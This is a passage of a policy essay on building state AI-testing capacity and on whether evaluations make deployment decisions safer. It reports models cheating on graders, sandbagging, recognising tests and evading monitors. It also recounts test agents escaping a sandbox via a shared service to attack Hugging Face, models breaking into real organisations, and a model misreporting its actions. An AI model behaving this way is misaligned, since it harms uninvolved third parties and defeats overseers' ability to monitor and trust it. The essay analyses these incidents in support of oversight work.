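CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered officials in September 2026 to stop saying "artificial intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million, which is about eight times CAISI's, not the ten times that Winter and Bullock reported in April. Matching it would cost the United States another $70 million a year, about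 0.01% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

CAISI has problems besides money. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since. CAISI also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

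The European AI Office is the only one of the three that enforces a binding law on AI developers, the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's Code of Practice, developers write a safety framework and a report on each model, and sometimes have to send them to the Office. The Office also has considerable freedom to decide which models are powerful enough for the strictest rules. But the Act applies to models rather than companies, and the Office can't change that, so its staff have had to advise companies on when a modified model counts as a new one. The staff call this a difficult question with potentially large economic implications. Winter and Bullock say slow hiring and political pressure to balance nationalities make it harder for EU bodies to recruit experts.

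### American changes since September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company agreed to monitor and control its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

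The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. On December 3 the companies agreed to have the internal team and auditor in place by the end of the year, and the board committees will aim to meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord places the expertise with the companies and their auditors, so officials will still need their own experts to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

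In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior official in the Department of War and the head of the government's personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that at its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. The 120-day period in the title ends around mid-February 2027.

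The Force brings together officials who are already powerful, but it doesn't obviously add many people who can test a model. The administration is instead moving its existing testers closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the White House's science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

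Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because working closely with the president would make it easier for CAISI to get his attention but also easier for the White House to suppress its findings.

### Why an informed government might act later and better

Winter and Bullock expect governments to oversee AI in any case. They argue that a well-informed government can safely wait before acting, because it will see dangers coming and can respond to them specifically. In their view, an uninformed government does too little until something alarming happens, and then does too much. CNAS makes a similar argument using the example of nuclear power, saying that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held the industry back for decades.

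A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the knowledge is worth. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it gains 10 points if it is dangerous and loses 4 if it is harmless. A government that can't tell which it is would expect restriction to be worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2,

so it does nothing and scores 0. A government with a perfect test restricts only a dangerous model, and can expect 0.2 × 10 = +2.

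Now suppose an accident elsewhere raises the estimated chance of danger to 40%. For the government without a test, restriction is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = +1.6, so it restricts the model despite a 60% chance that the model is harmless. The government with the test restricts the model only if it is dangerous, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = +4.

Real tests are imperfect. At the original 20%, a test that is right 80% of the time is still worth +0.96 points. If it is right only 60% of the time, acting on it loses 0.08 points on average, so officials should ignore it.

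Giving officials a test they can ignore can't make outcomes worse, on average, if they know how reliable it is, they want what the public wants, nobody else reacts to what they learn, and the test costs nothing. Most objections to state capacity are arguments that one of these conditions doesn't hold.

The American government's ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is some evidence for the fear that government will act hastily. A better-staffed CAISI might have suggested a narrower restriction, though officials might not have consulted it.

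Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Winter and Bullock cite two cases in which institutions failed to grasp exponential growth. In early 2020, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while solar power grew by roughly 25% a year. These examples support preparing early, but the people who made the mistakes had deep technical knowledge of their subjects, so hiring experts isn't enough.

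Winter and Bullock's premise that capacity takes years to build seems right, since governments have to recruit people, get them security clearances and set up secure places to test. CAISI's recent history suggests that a government can also lose capacity within months. If a new president can empty the agency, money spent today may not give a future government more options.

### Whether regulators would look for uses for their tools

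Winter and Bullock accept that an agency with strong tools may persuade itself that it needs to use them, but they argue that elected officials should supervise the agency and that keeping it ignorant would be a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. They add that the powers to hire experts and test models are not easily abused.

Their reply about supervision is weaker than it was in April, because legislators can't easily supervise an agency that has stopped publishing its work. Winter and Bullock also want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, as a reserve for emergencies. A large staff with too little work might well look for something to regulate, though research and emergency exercises could keep them busy.

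However, the government that issued the June ban had a very small testing agency. Officials can act harshly with the legal powers they already have. Cutting technical staff would leave those powers in place and remove some of the people who could advise against using them.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

A more serious worry is that a government could use its capacity against its own critics. The test case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Winter and Bullock, who published their essay during the dispute, wrote that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for legal positions it took in a contract negotiation.

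Officials had taken or threatened action to exclude Anthropic from the defence industry's supply chains and to force it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock point out that a government might need to do either of these quickly in a real emergency, for example to cut off a supplier whose models had become dangerous.

Excluding a company takes legal authority and a large budget for contracts, but no knowledge of how AI works. The department could have made that threat without any technical staff, so this half of the case supports the distinction between having technical knowledge and having the power to give companies orders.

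To force a company to change a model, officials have to specify the change and then check that the company made it. With few experts, they would have to rely on the company's word, and the company could pretend to comply. Good evaluators would make the threat of forced changes more credible, whether officials wanted to prevent a disaster or remove a safeguard that annoyed them.

Anthropic signed the September accord with the same administration. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary agreement, so their signatures are weak evidence that they approve of it.

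### Whether expertise would lead to militarization or racing

A government that understands AI better may want more of it for its armed forces. The American government already says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win. An intelligence chief leads the new Force, and the Department of War's representative on it is building the system through which AI companies will report incidents. If testers tell such officials that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the officials may see it as a potential weapon as well as a danger.

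Winter and Bullock reply that ignorance is more likely to produce a rushed national project. They discuss Aschenbrenner's prediction that the American government will suddenly take over AI development in an emergency. They argue that a government with other good options might not need to take over, and that if it did, better preparation would make the project go better. But someone who thinks such a project is the main danger would see its greater competence as a drawback.

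It is unclear which effect would be larger. Technical expertise can't have contributed much to the American commitment to racing, since the government's main testing agency had a budget of $10 million a year. Better testers might weaken that commitment by showing officials that the strongest models don't reliably follow orders, which matters to a military too. But they might also report that a rival is only a few months behind, which could make everyone hurry.

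The effects of technical expertise inside government depend heavily on which agency employs the experts. A civilian agency that publishes its results informs legislators and the public as well as the armed forces. If an intelligence service employs the experts, fewer people will learn what they find, and those people are likely to be thinking about foreign rivals.

### Whether AI companies would capture the agencies

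Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. AI agencies are unusually vulnerable to it because they need to hire from the companies whose models they test. An evaluator who hopes to return to a developer, where the pay may be many times higher, has a reason not to offend that company. Shared assumptions could matter as much as money, since people who spent years at a company may not think to question its methods.

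The reserve corps that Winter and Bullock propose would have the same problem more severely, because its members would keep their private jobs until an emergency and might then have to advise the government on whether to restrict their own employers.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may expect the agency to be friendly, but a careful company could also want a competent tester that makes its rivals act carefully too. Industry support therefore doesn't settle whether CAISI would be lenient with the companies it tests.

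A government that hired nobody from the industry would have few candidates and would depend even more on what companies choose to tell it. Ordinary precautions include barring evaluators from cases involving a former employer and making them wait before joining a company they have tested. Publishing evaluations probably helps most, because outside researchers can then notice a test that was too easy. At CAISI, political control could have the same result as industry capture, since critics fear that the White House would mute findings on the industry's behalf.

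A firmer legal basis could protect CAISI from some of this pressure. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the agency in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the agency harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### Whether the experts would do more good elsewhere

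If a researcher leaves a developer's safety team for a government job, the team loses only as much as her work was better than her replacement's, though that may be a lot if few people can do the job. If she leaves a team that was making models more powerful, the move may reduce risk both by giving the government an evaluator and by taking a researcher away from that team.

Suppose she achieves 5 points a year on a safety team, and the company could replace her with someone who achieves 4. If she moves to government, the team achieves 1 point less a year. The move is worthwhile if she achieves at least 1 point more in government than the next-best candidate. This will often be true at an agency with a few skilled staff and urgent work, but less often once the agency is large and she would be waiting for an emergency.

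This counts against Winter and Bullock's claim that governments should spend almost without limit. Money can eventually attract more people to the field, but the number of experts in any given year is limited. A reserve corps avoids most of the loss because its members keep their jobs, although the companies would also need them in an emergency.

### Which kinds of capacity an abusive government could use

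Winter and Bullock's main defence is that many kinds of capacity help a government protect its citizens without making it equally able to threaten them. To test this, let g be the gain if well-meaning officials hold a capacity, h the harm if abusive officials hold it, and a the chance that they are abusive. The capacity is worth having when

(1 − a)g > ah, or a < g ÷ (g + h).

The values below are invented.

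| Capacity | Gain under well-meaning officials | Harm under abusive officials | Chance of abuse above which it does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Reporting powers | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Emergency powers | 6 | 20 | 23% |

Winter and Bullock in effect claim that h is much smaller than g. This is most plausible for evaluation staff, who can't fine anyone or seize anything. But their results could still help an abusive government. For example, Winter and Bullock suggest measuring how reliably AI systems refuse illegal orders, then forbidding officials to use systems that do badly. A corrupt official could use the same scores to find the most obedient system. If abuse of evaluation staff did 2 points of harm instead of 0.5, the staff would be worth having only when the chance of abuse was below 50%.

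Reporting powers give officials information they can use against a particular company. Under the abandoned Biden-era rule, a hostile official could have leaked a company's safety test results and security details to a competitor, or searched them for an excuse to punish someone.

In the current American arrangement, who receives the reports is an obvious concern. Anthropic may have to report its failures through a system built by an official of the department it was fighting in April. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", although they had not yet made a rule defining a delay. A written rule with a fixed deadline, and a civilian agency to receive the reports, would better protect companies from arbitrary treatment.

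Emergency powers do the most harm in the wrong hands. Winter and Bullock agree, so they left expanding such powers out of their proposals. But a government without emergency powers may discover a serious danger and be unable to stop it. The dispute with Anthropic shows that the American government already has some kind of emergency powers, so legislators also have to decide how to limit those.

Lawmakers could make each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a court or Congress renews it. They could also bar officials from acting until a technical agency finds a danger. That would restrain officials only if the agency could refuse to make the finding, which is much harder for testers who report to the White House.

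## Whether evaluations lead to safer decisions

A testing agency's finding that a model is dangerous makes people safer only if the finding is right and somebody does something useful about it. So even if everyone agrees on measuring a danger, as Karnofsky hoped, more evaluations might not reduce it.

### Five steps from a test to lower risk

An evaluation of a dangerous model prevents harm if five things happen:

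1. The test measures the danger that people care about.
2. The model shows its full ability, or behaves as it would in real use.
3. The result reaches someone with the power to act.
4. That person acts, for example by delaying a release.
5. The action works.

If any step fails, the test prevents nothing. Suppose the steps have chances of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, each assuming that the steps before it succeeded. These numbers are invented. The chance that the evaluation prevents the harm is

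0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15.

If better tests raise the first number from 0.8 to 0.95, the total rises to about 0.18. If the developer becomes more willing to act, and the fourth number rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total rises to about 0.24. If the developer will release the model whatever the result, the fourth number is zero and testing doesn't help. The original total of 0.15 is itself too high if the developer would sometimes have held the model back without a test.

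### Measuring abilities beyond the hardest tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

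The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Measurement was easier for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It has become harder partly because METR is running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the result a lot.

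METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be sound, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. Sol's cheating on the capability test was also informative, because it gave evidence of how Sol tended to behave.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also spoil a good test by recognising it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3 model. They gave the model scenarios that tested whether it would misbehave, and checked whether its written reasoning showed that it suspected such a test. The share of samples showing this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run.

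In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers explained that this part of the training had aimed only to make the model more capable. Nobody had trained it on scenarios like the ones in the tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, although the model reasoned more about grading and monitoring in both kinds of test.

This awareness affects what models do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that deleting o3's remarks about being in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks into other samples lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested. The remarks didn't explain all of the good behaviour, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn suggests in *Eval Awareness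 is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that this may be because the model has several aims at once or still recognises the test after researchers delete the remarks.

Counting written remarks probably understates how often models are aware of being tested. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, but the model's written output mentioned being in a test in only 0.8%.

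*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The scores measure how well models can spot tests when asked, and a model that can do this won't necessarily think about it unprompted. Forkast reports that Apollo found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't directly comparable with o3's 20.6%.

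Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave worse, because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In tests of ability, the main worry is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing abilities. Occasional sandbagging needn't ruin an evaluation, because testers can look at the best of many attempts, but consistent sandbagging could. There is some evidence that newer models could sandbag consistently. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra was able to sandbag without detection.

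### Who learns the result

A developer's own results usually reach its managers quickly, but outside evaluators have less control over who sees theirs. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

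A company can also fail to notice what happens in its own tests. OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, which reassured METR that the company would probably catch anything worse. The next month, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, METR mainly overestimated how closely OpenAI watched its tests.

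### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest recent example of tests changing a decision. The company's safety framework already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

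In early August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI decided one evening that it couldn't rule out this level, and published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark, but it might have seen the problems in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In another test, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

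According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

The tests were not the only reason OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as a second reason. But Astra had no part in that attack, so the limits on its hacking features were probably due more to the tests.

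In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its assigned tasks without asking and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains as one between persistence on difficult tasks and staying within authorised limits. Giving up a planned product is costly, so this is fairly strong evidence that a bad test result can change a company's decision. But the decision came after months of public trouble over OpenAI's agents, and a company without that experience might have decided differently.

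Other bad results led to smaller changes. When OpenAI released the original Astra on September 3, it reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes these findings largely to tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and reports that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than Sol. OpenAI also added more monitoring. That is a reasonable defence, but the overview gives no threshold of monitorability below which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

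Testers have also disagreed about Astra. OpenAI used difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch announcement two days later gave 48% as the rate at which Sol went beyond its authorised target.) But in simulations, Britain's AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which are attacks through software that other people install. Both findings could be correct. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face attack, so Astra's perfect score may show only that OpenAI fixed that kind of failure.

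Developers can also change what a result requires of them. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without those safeguards. Under this rule, the response to a test depends partly on the least careful company, though Anthropic would gain little by holding back if a rival had already released something equally dangerous.

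### Whether the response fixes the danger

Restricting a feature works only if users can't get around the restriction. When OpenAI used known kinds of tricks to seek forbidden hacking help from Astra, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each of ten such attempts on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can block suspicious accounts.

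Retraining a model is harder to judge, because it might improve test scores without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. In one scenario, researchers gave o3 a reason to falsify records and pushed it strongly towards that goal. A late version from the experimental run misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, but the version that OpenAI released did so in only 0.7%. Reasoning about how it was being graded or watched also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well or to stop writing down this reasoning.

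For this reason, METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour in tests. A model that has learned to hide its faults can get the same score as one that has improved, and telling them apart requires evidence from inside the developer's systems.

### When people treat a pass as proof

People often treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test detects 70% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

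(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

If the test detects only 30% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 15%.

A weak test can be worse than no test if developers drop other precautions when a model passes. Suppose a developer would release an untested model with precautions that prevent half the expected harm, but would drop them if the model passed a test. If the test detects 30% of dangerous models and the developer withholds those, 70% of the expected harm remains, compared with 50% without the test. Under these assumptions, the test reduces harm only if it detects more than half of dangerous models. If the developer kept the precautions after a pass, the same test would leave 35% of the harm.

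A related criticism is that developers publish their results without showing how they support their conclusions. Mengesha wants developers to disclose both the warning signs they find and their reasoning for acting on them. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI concludes that its safeguards are good enough for release and gives the 91.5% refusal rate, but doesn't say what rate would have been too low. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra was even vaguer. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports didn't identify them.

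### "Safetywashing"

An older dispute is whether safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, measure safety at all. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many of them mostly measured general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score for each model. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores between the models.

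They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
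| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary ability tests. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on both and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. They said Google DeepMind had reported one such benchmark as a measure of safety, although its creators had intended it only as a comparison for a test of bias.

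Moral knowledge may still be useful, but the finding suggests that developers will probably improve it without any special safety work. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and they recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report that correlation. Their negative results are perhaps the most useful, because they identify problems that got worse as models became more capable.

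Later work on evaluation awareness showed another way that capability can raise a safety score. A newer model might do well on a power-seeking benchmark because it recognises that it is being tested, even if scores on that benchmark correlated only weakly with capability in 2024. Testers would therefore need to report how often models recognise a benchmark and recalculate old correlations for new models.

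### Safety cases, outside audits and tests for danger

Requiring a safety case is one response to the complaint about unexplained conclusions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) defines this as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. For a model that can hack, the developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that filters catch most of what gets past the refusals, and that monitors would stop the model if it acted on its own. The developer would give evidence for each claim, so that critics could challenge the weakest one. A safety case makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't improve the tests it relies on, and a company can still write a persuasive case from poor evidence.

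Outside audits can help if the auditors have enough access to the model. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and whatever tools the developer's own testers use to stop a model from recognising tests. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from better access. But its experiment on o3 supports the request. The experiment involved editing the model's reasoning to see whether its behaviour changed, which an ordinary customer can't do. Evaluators embedded in companies might get this access more easily than those who arrive shortly before a release.

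Testers can also try to demonstrate danger instead of safety. A model can hide its ability to break into a browser, but if it breaks in, sandbagging is no longer a concern. Failing to find a danger is much weaker evidence, so these tests are better for deciding when to add precautions than when to remove them. But they can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, particularly if the testers pushed it towards misbehaving, as they did in the scenario with falsified records.

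None of these replies would require anyone to act on an evaluation's result. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating which warning signs would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't follow the plan. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a commitment leaves them less freedom under competitive pressure. This expected resistance suggests that such commitments could change decisions.

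### When more testing capacity helps

A second evaluator is most useful if it finds what the first one misses. Suppose each detects 70% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, together they detect 91%. If both fail on the same models, because those models recognise both sets of tests, they still detect only 70%. A second evaluator that reruns familiar benchmarks therefore adds much less than one with different methods or deeper access.

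OpenAI defined the Critical level before it tested Astra, and it got the results while it could still limit the release. More testing capacity is likely to reduce risk in cases like that, but it mostly adds paperwork if the company has already settled on a release, if nobody has said which result would change the plan, or if the model can do more than the hardest task can measure.

If a government institute can't delay a model's release, doubling its staff would help most with companies that already take its results seriously, and much less with a company determined to release its model anyway.

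## Harm done by evaluations themselves

More testing means more chances for a test to go wrong. In 2026, AI models under test attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the testing. Evaluations may also raise risk gradually, by giving developers new targets to train models on and by showing attackers which abilities to look for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used a shared internal service as a message board, then exploited flaws in that service to get online.

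*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of work by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. They had quickly worked out how to get the hidden answers by cheating. But some agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which suggested that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. Agents most commonly joined the attack to learn how to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

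The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

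OpenAI blames the break-in on four kinds of behaviour: cheating for higher scores, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also blames itself for not applying its usual monitoring to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

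OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

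### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of them, its models broke into three organisations' systems. All six runs used tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

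Anthropic considered a break-in by Opus 4.7 the most harmful incident. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after recognising that the target was real.

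In July Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but it revised that explanation in September. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic had also found a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

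Anthropic paused some training and outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it added new controls. Meta and Google models behaved similarly in tests run with Irregular. Kumari lists the incident with Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak testing environments and access controls (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Britain's AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting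 harm, but says the margin for avoiding it was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI traces the behaviour to the agent's persistence on a hard task, open internet access and instructions that didn't rule out such actions. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

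METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic's first search missed a case.

### Whether testing created the danger

These incidents could mean that dangerous-capability testing creates the risk it is meant to prevent. The testers told models to break into computer systems, removed their usual safeguards and ran the tests many times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and working around obstacles. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but at that rate a developer that carries out 100,000 runs should expect about four.

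OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to conduct an attack.

The opposing view is that the behaviour would have appeared in use anyway, and that the tests exposed it early enough for pauses and repairs. OpenAI's agents had started leaving each other messages during training in May, weeks before the attack. The agent that deleted other jobs on Anthropic's computers was doing ordinary work, not taking a test. A criminal with a stolen or open model would also be running it without product safeguards.

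Replays of the AISI incident also suggest that the test wasn't the whole cause. Kumari reports that in replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. If the test alone had caused the behaviour, the models should have acted more alike.

However, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, so the test didn't protect the public from that model. Its benefit has to come from what OpenAI learned about its training and security, and what other companies learned from OpenAI.

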